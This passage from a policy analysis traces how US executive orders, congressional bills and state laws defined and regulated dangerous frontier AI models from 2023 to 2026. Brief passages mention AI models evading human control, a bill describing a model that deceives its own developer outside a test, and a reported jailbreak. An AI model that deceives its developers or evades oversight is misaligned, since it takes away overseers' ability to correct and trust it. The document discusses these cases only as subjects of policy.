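On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces in its notes on the federal AI statute. In it he called some existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The first complaint might apply to the reporting duty, but the second has no obvious connection with section 3(k), and neither concerns whether AI could help amateurs make weapons. The order did not replace the old category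 of dangerous models with a new one. It defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to the federal statute.

### The review of earlier actions

Actions that agencies take under an executive order can remain in force after the order is revoked. Section 5 of Executive Order 14179 therefore required three White House advisers, on science, AI and national security, to review "immediately" all actions taken under Executive Order 14110. They had to identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance", or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions until they could do so.

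This was narrower than a blanket repeal. The policy's aims included national security, so an official could have defended guidance on weapons risks as consistent with the policy. The advisers do not seem to have published a list of their findings, but what happened to most of the main products is known.

| Product | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Duty to report to the Commerce Department | Ended with the order |
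| BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule | Never became final |
| BIS's proposed rule for cloud companies | Lost one of its two presidential orders; no final rule seems to have appeared |
| Budget office memoranda on the government's own use of AI | The budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
| NIST's guidance on secure software development | Final since July 2024, and still public |
| NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1 | Still a second public draft |
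| NTIA's report on open weights | Still public |
| National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity | Came out in March 2025, after the revocation |
| Companies' testing agreements | Continued, and more developers joined |

The reporting duty, the only part of the programme that bound developers, ended at once. Executive Order 14148 removed Biden's instruction to collect reports, but not the power to collect them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The order would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending AI developers another questionnaire, but the department no longer had to send one.

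It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew its proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule imposes no duties. A later administration that wanted quarterly reports would probably have to start again, since BIS based the text on an order that has since been revoked.

The surviving documents were never binding. Developers could ignore NIST's guidance in both 2024 and 2025, so the reviewers had little to remove. They could have taken the documents down but evidently did not. The government still hosts guidance whose glossaries copy section 3(k) in full, which makes the definition look more current than it is.

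The testing agreements also did not depend on the order's legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed them voluntarily in August 2024, giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Coverage widened in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

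### A new name for the institute, and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented the change as a break with regulation, which he said officials had pursued in the name of national security. But the centre's tasks still included evaluating models for demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* likewise describes its main goal as unchanged.

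Under Biden, the word "safety" had covered many concerns, including discrimination and AI-generated abusive images. Dropping it narrowed the centre's public mission to national security, which almost everyone would agree includes AI-assisted weapons. Concern about the danger in the weapons clause therefore survived the change of government better than most of the other concerns.

The centre's second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably resulted from a change in official terminology. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

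*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, was the strategy that Executive Order 14179 had called for. It acknowledged that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, and named cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers and with agencies that had the relevant expertise.

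The plan's biosecurity section also recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. This screening would apply to purchases of genetic material, whereas section 3(k) covers models. A model might explain how to make a pathogen, but a person who follows the explanation may still need to order genetic material, which a supplier can refuse to sell. Of the activities listed in the weapons clause, the plan concentrates on "synthesize" and "acquire" and leaves "design" to voluntary testing.

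The Trump administration kept the concern about CBRN risk but dropped the legal test. The plan doesn't mention "non-experts" or include an equivalent of "substantially lowering the barrier", because nothing in it depends on whether a particular model meets a definition. It recommends evaluations and leaves the evaluators to decide which results would be worrying. NIST had taken a similar position in its second draft of AI 800-1, which no longer advised developers to set a threshold for each threat.

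### The road to the 2026 order

Concern about hacking brought a formal category back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had very strong cyber capabilities. Within weeks the White House was drafting an order on frontier models, and some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

The order nearly failed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then abruptly cancelled it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to endanger the American lead over China.

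He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main known change shortened the government's preview of new models from up to 90 days to up to 30. For a company that releases a new model every few months, a 90-day preview could have taken up most of the time between releases, so the shorter period made participation much more attractive. It also gave testers less time to find problems.

### Section 3, step by step

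Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 2 covers government networks, software flaws and the hiring of specialists, and section 4 covers prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 is the part that resembles Biden's order.

Under section 3(a), officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the work. NIST, the lead agency for testing guidance under Biden, is only one of the bodies they must consult.

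The next sentence has the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, make "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. The wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, or that he also decides whether each model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving him both jobs, and objects that the same official would write the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

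Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework with three elements:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and electricity companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might get it in November, or never, because section 3 doesn't set a length for the partners' stage. The 30-day figure can therefore understate how long the public waits for a model.

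The partners' stage also shows that the order treats covered frontier models as useful as well as risky. Section 2 calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a defender repair them. Biden's category treated the abilities in section 3(k) only as risks, and nobody proposed giving hospitals dual-use foundation models because of those abilities.

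Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one in this order anyway, because he would have needed a statute and invoked none.

### A test without CBRN weapons

Executive Order 14409 does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyber capability is the only capability that counts towards designation, and it corresponds to the second of the three examples in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110. The test has no counterpart to the first and third examples, which cover weapons and evading human control.

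This may matter less than it seems for the largest general models. A model that is among the best at hacking is likely to be near the front in biology too, so officials who receive it because of its hacking ability could also test it for biological risks. CAISI can already do so under its separate agreements. But biology testing would only be a side effect of the designation, and it would miss two kinds of model.

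One is a general-purpose model that is better at biology than at hacking, as gpt-oss-120b was in OpenAI's worst-case test. A future model with the same profile might help novices a great deal with a pathogen and still score below the NSA's threshold. The other is a specialised biological model, such as Evo 2, which has no cyber capability to measure. The 2026 order has no equivalent of the lower computing threshold that covered such models in 2023.

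The narrower test has a reasonable defence, although it leaves CBRN risk to the voluntary arrangements that existed before the order. Officials can measure hacking far more easily than help with weapons, because a model either breaks into a test system or does not, while testing for help with weapons can require novices to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. The NSA has the expertise to run hacking tests, and the danger that prompted the order was immediate. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy, away from AI safety and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. However, the fact that hacking is easier to measure does not show that CBRN risk is smaller.

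### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the government had completed the framework by its deadline, but would not disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group of companies, but planned to keep it from everyone else, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

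People briefed at those meetings disclosed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

If that account is right, the framework is both broader and narrower than the order. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, although the order's own test covers only cyber capability. That undefined phrase might therefore have brought CBRN risk back into scope. The order does not limit the category to closed models, but the framework reportedly excludes open release methods altogether. It also states that it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

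Excluding open-weight models goes against one of the main concerns of 2023, that their safeguards are the easiest to remove. Under the reported framework, a developer could take a model out of the category by publishing its weights, which it cannot undo. The practical argument for the exclusion is that a period of confidential access makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. But without the exclusion, the government could still have examined the model before its weights were published.

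During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Several officials from different parts of the administration would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more realistic but means that reviewers would find a serious problem when changes are most expensive.

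The White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". There is a stronger argument for keeping parts of the system secret. If test questions leaked, developers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. This is a good reason to classify the benchmark, a weaker reason to classify the threshold, and hardly a reason to withhold the rules on how a company applies, who may see its model and how long a review takes.

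Companies outside the meetings had the most to lose. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Even insiders were unsure what the framework meant. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted one as saying that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. It remained unreleased in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed the unanswered questions for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). They included which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign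 governments.

Everyone could read section 3(k) and argue about its wording, including the terms "substantially" and "easily", which drew complaints. A developer in 2024 could also work out in advance whether it would have to report. Under the 2026 order, a developer has to ask the government and cannot check the answer without seeing the threshold.

| | 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) | 2026 order (Executive Order 14409) |
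| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger covered | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and similarly serious risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Trigger | Capability definition in section 3(k); for reporting, a computing threshold | A level of performance on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce, who set the technical conditions for reporting | Director of the NSA |
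| Publicity | Definition and threshold public, company reports confidential | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished |
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports, but no approval before release | None; they may offer up to 30 days' access |

### The companion memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which called for guidance on dual-use foundation models, was separate from the 2023 order, so the revocation in January 2025 did not affect it. It remained in place until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), three days after the frontier model order.

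The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" the earlier Biden memorandum, which it describes as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". The law firm Crowell & Moring also lists the rescission among the new memorandum's provisions. A presidential instruction about dual-use foundation models had thus remained in place for more than 16 months after the order that created the category was revoked.

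NSPM-11 has a different purpose from the Biden memorandum it replaced. It directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, and to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. EPIC objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect civil rights and privacy, which Biden's version emphasised.

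NSPM-11 has one link to the theft of dangerous models. In support of the June order, it directs the NSA and other agencies to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, perhaps through joint testing and technical support. The 2023 order, by contrast, required companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights.

### How voluntary is it?

Critics disagreed over whether the June order did too little or gave officials too much power. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to gain influence over other aspects of AI, including what models say.

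Events soon gave Thierer some support. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress writes that the controls removed both from public access, while the Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not reliably separate its foreign users from its American ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold.

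Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It told customers that it had shown the government its plans and that it would start with a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI a "green light" to release the model widely.

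The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that these steps are in effect a licensing system. It thinks that no law requires a company to wait for permission, but that a company that had just watched Anthropic lose access to its customers would find a request hard to refuse. It considers the 2023 order's requirements for AI and cloud companies small in comparison.

The argument is persuasive about June and July, with two qualifications. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law, not Executive Order 14409, and could have done so without the order. The government also didn't finish its framework until August, so neither episode shows how the framework works. By November Anthropic was offering a newer version of Fable to everyone. Still, whether a request amounts to a requirement depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and in 2026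 no developer could be sure what would happen.

The criticism leaves room for government intervention. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Federation of American Scientists asks for less. It would let federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments, and it would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

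Others see more danger in formal control. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and benefit their Chinese rivals. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had argued that CAISI's existing tests were enough and needed no new law. It wrote that a regulatory choke point would eventually become a political tool for whoever was in power. The institute concludes that no such power should exist, while the Center for American Progress, which has much the same concern about political misuse, wants a statute to confine it.

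The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, officials may define the category too narrowly, or 30 days may be too short to find problems. It also warns that federal systems holding details of the most capable models would become a target for spies. The 2024 BIS proposal had raised the same worry about stolen information.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a separate accord on frontier models with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

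According to Mascellino, the internal controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities during training and deployment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This brings back explicit mention of biological and chemical dangers. Like the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the list names risks to monitor but sets no cut-off.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. However, the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

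The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

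## Bills in Congress that reused the wording

Members of Congress began copying section 3(k) while the 2023 order was still in force. The closest copy is in the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill on export controls. It reused the weapons clause almost word for word, but for licensing instead of reporting. Later bills kept the order's description of a foundation model, cut the minimum size to one billion parameters and left out the weapons clause. None of these bills is known to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

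### What the ENFORCE Act would have controlled

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats. BIS, the office that was collecting reports under the 2023 order, also runs American export controls. It could stop the sale of advanced chips to China, but McCaul argued that it lacked clear legal authority over the AI systems that companies train on those chips. The committee warned in a summary that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

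The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to address "covered artificial intelligence systems". Under the introduced text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*ENFORCE Act*, 2024), the president could have required a licence to export such a system. He could also have required Americans, "wherever located", to get a licence for other activities that might support its design, development or use. That requirement could have applied to an American engineer working for a laboratory in Shanghai, so the definition would have helped decide whom Americans could work for as well as which systems could be exported.

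These powers were optional. The bill itself would not have put any model under licence.

### The interim definition, phrase by phrase

The sponsors took the order's capability test and removed the description of the model around it.

| Element | Section 3(k) of the 2023 order | ENFORCE Act, interim definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | An AI model | An AI system, including its weights |
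| Training | Broad data, generally with self-supervision | No criterion |
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | No criterion |
| Range of uses | Wide | No criterion |
| Modification | "could be easily modified" | "could foreseeably be modified" |
| What is at risk | Security, the national economy, public health or safety | National security and foreign policy |
| Who gets help with weapons | "non-experts" | "experts or non-experts" |
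| Which weapons | CBRN | CBRN "or weapons of mass destruction" |
| Cyber example | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "offensive cyber operations" |
| Safeguards | Disregarded, in a separate final sentence | Disregarded, in a phrase inside the test |
| Systems not yet shown to be dangerous | Only if easy to modify | Also if they can "reasonably be expected" to have the capabilities |

The bill had no size criterion, whether in parameters, data or computing power. This closed some gaps in the order, since a specialised biological model such as Evo 2 or a small general model could have qualified. Because the bill referred to systems, a chatbot that operates a protein model could have counted as one covered system, even if neither part was dangerous alone. But the bill had no substitute for the order's computing threshold, which had determined which companies had to report. If the president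 had required licences for all covered systems, a university group with a small model would have had to work out for itself whether the model met the capability test.

Adding "experts" suits a law aimed at foreign governments, whose weapons programmes employ trained scientists. The wording would have covered the experts' gain in the earlier worked example, and also the help that Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give to well-resourced groups. But laboratories buy AI because it helps experts. Software that lets a chemist plan a synthesis faster may be useful for both medicines and poisons, and the definition would have relied on the word "substantially" to separate the two. A company that misjudged this under the order would have filed a needless report, but under a licensing rule it might have lost a sale or broken the law.

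The change from "easily" to "foreseeably" made the test whether a modification could be predicted, rather than how much effort it would take. OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss-120b was not easy, but it was foreseeable because OpenAI had anticipated it. The change is sensible for export control because a foreign government has the resources for work that an amateur could not do. The new wording is not broader in every case, since a simple technique that nobody had thought of could make a modification easy but not foreseeable. Exporters would also have had to predict what a buyer's engineers might manage years later.

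The sponsors moved the language on safeguards into the middle of the definition, directly before "such as by". Refusals and filters still didn't affect whether a system was covered, so a company would have needed a licence even for a well-protected product. Officials could have considered its protections when deciding whether to grant the licence. The move also made the sentence harder to read, because the three examples now follow a phrase about users "taking advantage of the relevant capabilities". A lawyer could argue that the examples illustrate what the safeguards prevent, though the sponsors probably didn't intend that reading.

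Another change let officials cover a system before anyone had demonstrated a dangerous ability. A system qualified if it could "reasonably be expected" to have one, for example because it performed as well as models in which such abilities had "emerged unexpectedly". This would have helped with a weakness of the weapons clause, which testers can apply only to a finished model, and only slowly. It would also have let the government require a licence for a model just because it performed like a dangerous one. Two models with equal scores on general tests can have very different abilities in biology, particularly if one developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

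The remaining edits are smaller. Removing "powerful" extends the cyber example to more modest attacks, though the system must still pose a serious risk. The added phrase "weapons of mass destruction" may cover little beyond CBRN weapons, but US criminal law also applies the phrase to ordinary bombs, and the bill did not define it.

All this wording in McCaul's bill was meant to be temporary. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to write a final definition in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the interim text would have stayed in force. The bill made the capability test temporary, whereas the 2023 order had made the computing threshold temporary. The bill gave the Commerce Department almost no direction on the final definition, beyond considering "technical and non-technical factors" that would promote national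 security.

### Objections and replies

In a letter of 21 May 2024, the ACLU (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute criticized the bill on civil liberties grounds. They warned that it would let the Commerce Department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, because putting a model online makes it available abroad and so counts as an export.

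Export rules already exempt "published" software, but only if people can pass it on without restriction. Many developers call a model open while limiting it to research or forbidding harmful uses, so the exemption might not have applied to those models. The four groups asked that the bill or a committee report instruct BIS to make the exemption fit open AI systems.

In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul answered that BIS could write controls for closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". He was predicting how officials would behave; the introduced bill has no exemption for open models, and its definition of an AI system expressly includes weights. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* quotes Tobias Mann of The Register, who thought developers might hesitate to upload a model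 at all if a download by a Chinese national could get them into trouble.

The four groups also objected that the words "such as by" could make the definition cover any AI system whose capabilities pose a serious risk to national security. For comparison, they cited the export rules on "technical data" about munitions, which courts have upheld. Those rules cover only information needed to design, produce or operate a weapon. A court might well have read the bill's general words in light of the examples, but an exporter would have had to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

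This lack of a limit was part of their free speech argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The letter acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether it also protects model weights, which people do not use to explain ideas to each other. But it pointed out that the bill covered whole systems, including any source code. If a court applied closer scrutiny, the government would have to show that the danger was more than speculative and that the law was narrowly tailored to it.

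The ACLU and its co-signatories knew of no such evidence on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That point was fair in May 2024 but is weaker now, because government lawyers could cite the 2026 study of novices at a computer and developers' own warnings about skilled users. The laboratory trial, however, would support the ACLU's side.

SIIA, the software industry association, objected for more practical reasons. In its letter to the committee, *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), it supported the sponsors' aims but had "grave concerns" about licensing. It argued that delays would help foreign competitors and that there was no agreed baseline for evaluating the risks the bill addressed. It also said that AI systems are constantly learning, which makes them a poor fit for licences. This overstates how much a deployed model changes, since its weights normally stay fixed until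 the developer updates them. But developers update their models often, and a licence for one version might not cover the next.

SIIA noted that the order's category "forms the basis" of the bill's definition. It advised letting the reporting process under section 4.2 mature before considering whether the country needed anything more, but Trump ended that process eight months later.

Supporters replied that the bill gave BIS a power without requiring BIS to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) adds that the most advanced systems will soon cost billions of dollars to build but almost nothing to move across a border, which is a good argument for some legal control over weights. Its claim that controls would be "narrowly targeted" is less convincing. It describes the bill as reaching only the most advanced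 systems, but the definition has no such criterion. It also describes controls on systems "identified as essential to U.S. national security", but the bill's list of items that could need a licence applies that condition only to other technologies. The controls would therefore have been narrow only if BIS had chosen to limit them.

### The vote, and the end of the bill

The committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 May 2024, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The vote was 43 to 3. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists 12 sponsors, eight Republicans and four Democrats. The sponsors included Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, so the wording from Biden's order had support from leaders of both parties.

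A bill with that much support can still wait a long time for a full House vote, so sponsors often try to attach their text to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The law firm Akin reported in *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* that the ENFORCE Act was among the amendments filed for the 2025 defence bill.

The attempt failed on 11 June 2024, when the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may propose on the House floor, allowed 350 amendments but not the ENFORCE Act. McCaul's only amendment listed in the committee's *House Report 118-551* (2024) is number 294, which called for a study of how military hospitals sterilise medical instruments. The committee did not explain why it left out the ENFORCE Act.

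LegiScan shows no action on H.R. 8315 after the vote in May, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. That month, without waiting for the bill, BIS issued the short-lived AI Diffusion rule, which covered the weights of advanced closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The department acted both times despite the gap in the law that McCaul described, although a clear statute would have made its actions easier to defend in court.

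### Foundation models with a billion parameters

Other members of Congress reused the order's description of a general-purpose model for purposes that had little to do with weapons. On 15 May 2025, four months after the revocation, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Eric Schmitt introduced S. 1775, a bill on how the Pentagon buys AI and cloud computing. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) described it as a reintroduction and named three sponsors of a House version.

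The *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Warren and Schmitt, defines a foundation model in two alternative ways. A model qualifies if it generally uses self-supervision, has at least one billion parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also qualifies if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. The definition therefore includes a harmless chatbot that meets the first test, and a tiny specialist program that is dangerous enough to meet the second. Executive Order 14110 required a model to meet both its general description and its capability test.

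The bill would require competitive bidding for the Pentagon's purchases of foundation models and stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without permission. Those rules should apply to ordinary models, so it makes sense that the low minimum size brings in nearly all general language models. Including the risk language is odd, because a model's ability to cause a disaster has no obvious bearing on whether the Pentagon should invite several bids. The drafters seem to have carried it over from the order without needing it, though they left out all three examples, including the weapons clause.

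S. 1775 was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025).

H.R. 8094, which Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced on 26 March 2026, uses the order's language more carefully. It would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules on what companies must disclose about their models. Beyer had proposed an earlier bill of the same name less than two months after Biden signed the order (Falls Church News-Press, 2023).

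The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) separates the description from the danger. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, generally uses self-supervision, "generally contains" at least one billion parameters and is general in its design and uses. The capability test appears in a different definition, that of a "covered entity", meaning a provider with duties under the bill. A provider is covered if its foundation model meets any one of four conditions:

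- It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, high performance at tasks that "could pose a significant risk" to security, the economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- It has more than 10 million monthly downloads.
- Its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the provider's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

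The first condition is much looser than the order's. "Could pose a significant risk" is weaker than "pose a serious risk", and its mention of civil rights would bring in a model that is good at sorting job applicants. But this condition matters less, because a large provider will usually meet one of the numerical conditions anyway. The FTC would also have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking enforcement action.

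The bill lets the FTC update the number of "monthly output instances" in the first condition, which contains no number. An earlier draft probably had a usage threshold there, and someone replaced it with the order's capability test without correcting the later paragraph.

Beyer and his co-sponsors also kept the order's sentence on safeguards, but attached it to the definition of a foundation model, where it has little effect. The sentence was written for a test of dangerous capabilities, and the bill's definition contains no such test. At most, the sentence might prevent a company from arguing that a general model is no longer general because filters confine it to, say, questions about banking.

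The bill has no weapons clause, so nobody would need to decide whether a model "substantially" helps anyone make or use weapons. Companies would have to describe their models' test performance and precautions on 12 subjects, including biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, elections, education and hiring. A company could black out details to protect public safety or national security, so the published version might contain little detail. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt, but the bill does not define the term, and a developer that publishes its weights but not its training data could not be sure of qualifying. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

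The three invented models from the earlier comparison show how far these definitions have diverged. The last column shows only whether each model is a foundation model. A foundation model's provider would have duties only if it also met one of the four conditions.

| | 2023 order | ENFORCE Act | S. 1775 | H.R. 8094 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot, 400 billion parameters | In, if dangerous | In, if dangerous | In | In |
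| General model, 8 billion parameters | Out | In, if dangerous | In | In |
| Protein model, 30 billion parameters | Out | In, if dangerous | In, if dangerous | Out |

### Newer bills with different wording

A bill can use the term "foundation model" without taking its definition from the order. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, defines it as a model "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. This is close to the 2021 Stanford definition and includes no minimum size or test of danger. The bill gives a standards centre at NIST many jobs, including examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre could do this without classifying any model. Senator Todd Young introduced the bill on 26 February 2026 with one fellow Republican and two Democrats,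 and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

By July 2026 a further House bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), had adopted different terms for the most serious dangers, referring to "frontier models" and "catastrophic risk". Like the order, it addresses AI that deceives the people in charge of it. However, it describes an event in which a model uses deception against its own developer outside a test designed to provoke it, whereas section 3(k) of the order covered a model that was merely capable of such deception.

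## State laws and a federal draft that worded the risk differently

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that keep the 2023 order's computing threshold but drop its weapons clause. The laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure Biden had used as a stopgap. They describe the danger by the quality of a model's help and the number of people it could hurt, and do not mention non-experts. A federal draft from June 2026 changed the wording again.

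### Mass casualties in SB 1047

California's legislature first tried different wording in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order. For instance, the bill's definition of a large computing cluster repeats the order's figures of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 gigabits.

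The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It did not require broad data or general use, so a specialised protein model would have counted if it was large and expensive enough. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million, and at that price training would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the cost threshold would have excluded larger and larger models.

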